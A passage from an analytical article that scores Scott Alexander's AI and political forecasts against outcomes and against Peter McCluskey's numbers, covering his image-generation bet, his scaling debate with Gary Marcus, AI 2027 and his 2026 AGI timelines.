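Lower scores are better, so Alexander won comfortably. Of the 0.66 difference between the totals, 0.35 comes from the prediction about trucks and 0.27 from the one about the car for sale. McCluskey agreed, writing that he did "much worse" on those two items and that there was little difference on the rest.

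The StarCraft dispute and Brooks's objection about robotaxis don't affect the gap between the two men's scores, because both men said 70% on the first and 80% on the second. But if both rulings went against Alexander, his own score would worsen from 0.06 to about 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything.

The ruling on Tesla affects the comparison much more. If a Tesla with the $15,000 software counted as a self-driving car, Alexander and McCluskey would nearly tie, with scores of 0.127 and 0.137. McCluskey also did a little better on the seventh item if the answer was "more", since he gave that answer 60% and Alexander gave it 50%.

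Even accepting the rulings in the table, six items are weak evidence. If the items were independent, Alexander's probabilities would give this exact set of outcomes a 20% chance and McCluskey's a 5% chance, which favors Alexander by four to one. But items 1 to 4 all depended on how fast self-driving vehicles arrived, so the two men really had one large disagreement, and Alexander was right about it.

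He was also somewhat lucky. His own probabilities implied that he would be on the wrong side of 50% for an average of 1.4 of the six items, but he was wrong on none. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same probabilities would expect a score of about 0.17, the same as McCluskey's.

Alexander deserves credit for doubting self-driving cars when the industry was promising them. Brooks keeps a slide of the dates by which carmakers, their suppliers and ride-hailing companies had said they would have them. When he reviewed it in that later scorecard, none of the cars due by then had arrived. Anyone who had believed the companies in 2018 would have put well over 30% on item 4.

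McCluskey judged that he had done "a bit worse than Scott" overall. He was slightly behind in most fields and slightly ahead on American politics.

### What the list left out and got wrong

None of the seven AI predictions is about generating text or images, the part of AI that changed most. Four are about vehicles, one is about a video game and two are about the AI safety field. By the grading date, anyone with an internet connection could have a computer write an essay or draw a picture.

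On the fifth anniversary of the list, readers on The Motte, a discussion forum, reviewed it in a thread titled *Five More Years*. In one exchange, a participant complained that no one had predicted ChatGPT or the image generator DALL-E, and the participants then found Alexander's sentence about images and stories made to a prompt. He was predicting only how people would react if this happened, so the sentence shows that he had thought of the possibility but not that he expected it by 2023.

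Alexander could have given a probability for a specific AI milestone. His *Through a Glass Darkly* recounts that in 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would be able to write high school essays, fold laundry, and beat humans at Angry Birds. A similar item with a five-year deadline would have tested his view of AI progress far better than the item on MIRI's survival did. His good score on the AI items mostly reflects caution about a technology that turned out to advance slowly, so it can't show whether he would have been too cautious about the one that advanced quickly.

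His worst misses were in American politics. He gave a 1% chance that Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be substantially overturned, and the Supreme Court overturned it in June 2022. He gave a 70% chance that at least one state would approve single-payer health care, and none did. He gave a 20% chance that a state would decriminalize hallucinogens, and Oregon did in 2020.

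The squared gap on Roe alone is 0.98, nearly three times the total for the six AI items. Alexander made four predictions at 1% on this list, and a calibrated forecaster would see one or more of the four come true only about 4% of the time. A Republican president was already appointing justices in 2018, so 1% was hard to defend even then. McCluskey also gave Roe 1%. On single-payer health care he said 60%. A lower number would have scored better, and he noted that he was tempted to give one but that Alexander probably knew more about the subject.

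Alexander gave a 95% chance that at least one of his predictions would be "horrendously wrong", and his prediction about Roe is a good candidate. He also gave an 80% chance that he would "totally miss" the most important trend of the next five years.

Whether he did depends on which trend is meant and how strictly one reads "totally". If it was the pandemic, he came fairly close to predicting it. He wrote that any global catastrophe in the period would probably come from somebody doing something stupid or awful with infectious diseases, and that even a small scare would set off a massive and clumsy response. He also gave a 20% chance that a bioengineering project would kill at least five people, which nobody can grade without knowing where COVID came from. If the trend was AI that writes and draws, he wrote one conditional sentence about it and gave no probability.

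## AI forecasts made since 2022 and where they stand

By February 2023, programs that write and draw were well known to people who followed AI, and Alexander's list for 2028 has many items about them. The table covers ten of the list's AI items. "Met" means the event has already happened, on a fair reading of the wording. The other labels are judgements as of December 2026, and no result is final before February 2028.

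| Item | Alexander's probability | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI visibly moves a big economic indicator | 15% | Open | No large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026 |
| AI plays arbitrary computer games at human level, with unlimited practice | 25% | Open | Should be at least as likely as the next item |
| The same without practice | 10% | Open | Traders said 47% in April 2026 |
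| A useful product with a scratchpad or stable memory | 50% | Met | Reasoning models since 2024 |
| A short cartoon clip made to order | 40% | Met | Video generators such as Sora 2 |
| A film to order, equal to big-budget movies | 2% | Leaning no | A film must hold together for far longer than a clip |
| A philosophy paper good enough for a journal | 65% | Leaning yes | AI already does publishable mathematics |
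| 350,000 Americans talk monthly to an AI advertised as a therapist or coach | 5% | Open | Depends on "advertised as" |
| 350,000 Americans talk weekly to an AI they consider a romantic companion | 33% | Leaning yes | Needs only one American in a thousand |
| AI is a bigger political issue than abortion | 20% | Open | Alexander set no measure |

Both items already met were easy to meet. A scratchpad is text that a model writes for itself while it works on an answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander counts this method among the landmark discoveries behind modern AI. The cartoon clip only had to "kind of" resemble the request. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 does much better, and *Checking in on AI-2027* notes that its app reached third place on the App Store within 48 hours of its release in September 2025.

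Peter McCluskey again published his own probabilities on Bayesian Investor next to Alexander's. In 2018 he was too optimistic about self-driving trucks, but this time his optimism looks better justified. He gave the cartoon clip a 75% chance, for a Brier penalty of 0.06 compared with Alexander's 0.36. They disagree most about whether AI would be a bigger political issue than abortion, which McCluskey gave a 55% chance.

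Alexander has a Manifold market for the no-practice games item. It requires the AI to succeed in only a little over half of the games and lets it learn ten times more slowly than a human amateur. An AI that could do this could presumably also become a mediocre player with unlimited practice, so the item that Alexander put at 25% should now stand at 47% or higher. McCluskey thought there was about a 40% chance that nobody would be able to settle either item.

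The grade on the economic forecast may depend on what counts as AI's "direct effect". Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI had not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. But Alexander's forecast requires only a visible bump, and spending on data centers could produce one before AI replaces any workers. Alexander would then have to decide whether the bump was an effect of AI or of investors' hopes for AI.

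If Alexander's ten probabilities were well calibrated, one would expect 2.65 of these events to happen by February 2028. Two have happened with fourteen months to go, and two more look likely. He may have been too cautious, but this is weak evidence because the predictions are few and closely related.

### "Advertised as" a therapist

The therapist item could fail even if AI therapy became very common. Someone who tells ChatGPT about her depression every night doesn't count, because OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant. McCluskey expected millions of people to use AI this way, but he gave the item only a 6% chance because he thought companies would be too cautious to advertise an AI therapist.

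The words "or coach", however, make the condition easier to meet. On a literal reading, a running app with a talking AI coach would qualify, and 350,000 monthly users is not many for a popular app. Alexander was probably thinking of life coaches, but he didn't write that. He also allowed himself to judge by impression, based on whether he heard about the phenomenon about as often as he would expect with that many users. The companion item avoids the advertising problem because it depends on how users themselves see the relationship.

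### The image-generation bet

Alexander's best-known AI forecast is a $100 bet from June 2022. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, an image generator that matched the mood of a request but got its details wrong. When asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew the right sort of objects in the wrong colors and places. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality. Alexander expected "a few months of future research" to fix such problems.

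A commenter called Vitor thought this naive. In his view the failures showed that the system had no internal model of the world, and a true solution might be as hard as human-level AI. The two men agreed on five test prompts, which Alexander's July 2025 post *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
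- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

On June 1, 2025, they would give these prompts to the best image model available, chosen by Alexander, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images had every detail right. The writer Gwern Branwen would judge any dispute. The images could show robots instead of people, because some models would not generate images of humans.

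These terms were kinder to Alexander than they look. If a model gets any single image right with probability $p$, its chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

A model that gets each image right only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct image in ten tries. With the same odds on all five prompts, it would have about a 77% chance of winning the bet, which requires success on at least three.

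DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts. That September, Alexander persuaded a Google employee to run them on Imagen, which the public couldn't yet use. He judged its images for the cat, llama and basketball prompts correct and declared that he had won the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). He claimed only that Imagen had improved enough at compositionality to win the bet and to give "some evidence" that ordinary progress would solve the problem.

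Readers objected that the pictures weren't right. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his professional raters check the pictures, and they accepted only the cat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe. The robot farmer didn't look much like a farmer, and his basketball was closer to orange than red. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, went further in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (2022), comparing the episode to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. Alexander answered that Google had done what he asked and that any fault was his own. He withdrew the claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

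Chen's team tried again in January 2024 with DALL-E 3, which got two prompts right. The result surprised forecasters. The community forecast in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) had given a 90% chance of a win, and traders on prediction markets had given 62%. In December 2024 a reader posted results from Google's Imagen 3 in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* and found them fairly convincing. Alexander later scored a set of Imagen 3 pictures from that month at three out of five, just enough to win the bet, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm the score.

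On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole image had a yellow tint. Alexander conceded that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some prompts right partly by coincidence.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus argued that success on a few prompts that had been public for years doesn't show a general mastery of compositionality. He was right, and Alexander himself had found that 4o still made mistakes when asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline and a raven holding a key. But memorized prompts can't explain much of the improvement, because Marcus also tried a new one, a scientist in a nightclub holding a frisbee with a basketball on top, and 4o drew it correctly.

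Alexander won the bet fairly, but his estimate of "a few months" was far too short. By the scoring in his 2025 post, the first passing result came two and a half years after he made that estimate.

### The dispute with Marcus over scaling

The bet grew out of a wider argument about whether AI would reach human level mainly through scaling, meaning using more data and computing power with the same basic design. Marcus took GPT-3's failures as a sign that something was missing. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2022), Alexander replied that newer models had fixed most of the failures Marcus had listed earlier. He called himself "close to 50-50" on whether human intelligence came from scaling up something like a chimpanzee's.

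He ended with five probabilities. The safest was a 97% chance that before 2030 someone would release a language model that even Marcus would call significantly better than the best of 2022. Marcus agreed there was a little room for improvement, so the two barely disagreed on this forecast. Newer models have since met it by any ordinary standard.

The two forecasts that did divide them are about AGI, or human-level AI, and Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, a page in the online index to Alexander's posts, preserves both men's numbers:

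| AGI is possible without... | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| any paradigm shift | 40% | 10% |
| something like symbol manipulation | 66% | 20% |

Symbol manipulation means working with explicit rules and stored statements, as older AI programs did. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus accepted both forecasts as bets. He rejected two of the others as too vague, since almost any future system could count as "deep learning-based" or as a "descendant" of GPT-3.

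Neither bet can be settled until AGI exists, and even then the two men may disagree about what happened. Marcus said that making the language model just one component of a larger system with a memory for stated facts would count as a paradigm shift. AI agents that keep notes and run code already come close to that, though Alexander could reply that the language model still does the thinking. In a later comment on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus maintained that his main claim had been about the limits of scaling training data alone. Chain-of-thought reasoning partly supports this claim, because it improved models in a different way.

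By 2026 Alexander had come to think that the answer matters less than it seems. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted $a$ years will probably last about as long again. His numbers fit the formula

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally big discovery is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it takes three years or less. He concluded that even someone who is sure that AGI needs such a discovery should take an early date seriously. A weakness of this argument is that the odds apply to any discovery on that scale, and the next one might not be what AGI requires.

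### His part in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent around the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. Alexander helped with the writing and publicity, but does not take credit for the forecast itself. He thought the scenario was too fast to be the most likely outcome and gave progress at that speed about a 20% chance. He said his timelines were somewhat longer than the typical team member's.

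The scenario has held up well so far. Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of its pace. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. If the 70–90% pace continued, the events the scenario places in late 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. But the scenario speeds up sharply once AI does the research, so a good match in the early part is weak evidence for the later part, which matters most.

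### "My AI Opinions"

Alexander gave his current forecast in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In the single scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031.

His main reason is that the length of the tasks AI can complete is growing exponentially, a trend that would take AI past human performance near the early end of that range. AGI could come sooner if AI speeds up its own development. A shortage of computing power around 2028 could delay it, as could some weakness that is hard to see now because AI's other faults are more obvious.

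Alexander separated what AI can do from what employers use it for. The "diffusion gap" is the time between AGI and when AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs. He gave a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. He noted that personal computers took about twenty years to spread through workplaces and that AI has so far spread faster.

Alexander gave a 20% chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity will want to do so. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential, such as a dictatorship with abhorrent values. The combined risk is $0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.30 = 44\%$. In 2023 he had put existential risk from AI at 33%, according to a post that *GPT-4* quotes, but he may have defined the risk differently then.

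The 25% figure drew the most criticism in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. One reader argued that if Alexander believed it, he should expect employment in knowledge work to collapse by the end of 2027, and offered him a bet at three to one. Others replied that this ignored the diffusion gap. Multiplying the two 25% chances gives a one in sixteen chance that AI will be doing half of these jobs by 2030. Alexander's own estimate is probably higher, since fast progress and fast adoption would tend to occur together, and AGI in 2028 with very quick adoption would also qualify, but he is still far from predicting a collapse by the end of 2027.

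A better objection is that the last 10% of the work may be the bottleneck. People who can do it would become more valuable, and companies might hire more of them. AI could then meet Alexander's definition of AGI without causing the job losses people associate with the term. Someone who appears to be Alexander accepted part of this objection in a reply, noting that AI was already writing over 90% of code while the market for programmers had barely changed.

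Another reader doubted that AI companies would overcome limits such as hallucinations and heavy energy use. Someone, again apparently Alexander, replied by asking how today's AI compares with that of three years ago. The reader answered that smartphones had also improved quickly and then levelled off, and put the odds of AGI by 2027 near zero. Three years of rapid improvement are a good reason to expect more progress, but they don't by themselves justify a 25% chance of AGI within eighteen months. That estimate is justified only if the trend also extends from tasks with clear goals to the messier parts of ordinary jobs. One reader thought that Claude Fable, Anthropic's newest model at the time, already met the definition, but another said that it still got stuck in loops and wrote nonsense.

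In 2026, the blogger Freddie deBoer offered a bet that AI would not transform the economy by February 2029. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gave him about a 60% chance of winning, even though deBoer wins only if every condition on a long list holds. The bet is an imperfect test of AI's progress, because deBoer could lose if one small occupation shrank by half, or win even if AGI had arrived but few companies had adopted it.

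### Too fast, then too slow

In his early misses, Alexander expected AI to progress faster than it did. He thought image generators would improve within months, and Vitor reminded him that in 2020 he had predicted language models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022.

In his later misses, he underestimated how fast AI would progress. The cartoon clip arrived more than two years before the deadline. He also gave a 30% chance to a scientific advance at least as exciting as AI causing a notable rise in new drug applications. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. In January 2025, he still thought most people would put a Nobel-quality discovery by AI in 2026 at about the 95th percentile of fast progress.

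Todd compared forecasts with results and found that nearly everyone else had made the same mistake. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like Navier–Stokes was about 2054. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too conservative in early March.

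Todd's explanation of his own errors also fits the change in Alexander's errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. Alexander wrote the 2028 list before the speedup, when a forecast based on recent experience was bound to predict too little progress.

He did better in 2025, when he called *AI 2027* plausible but somewhat too fast. That view implies about 70–90% of the scenario's pace, though he published too few dated forecasts of his own for anyone to score him properly. The economy is the exception to Todd's finding, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.
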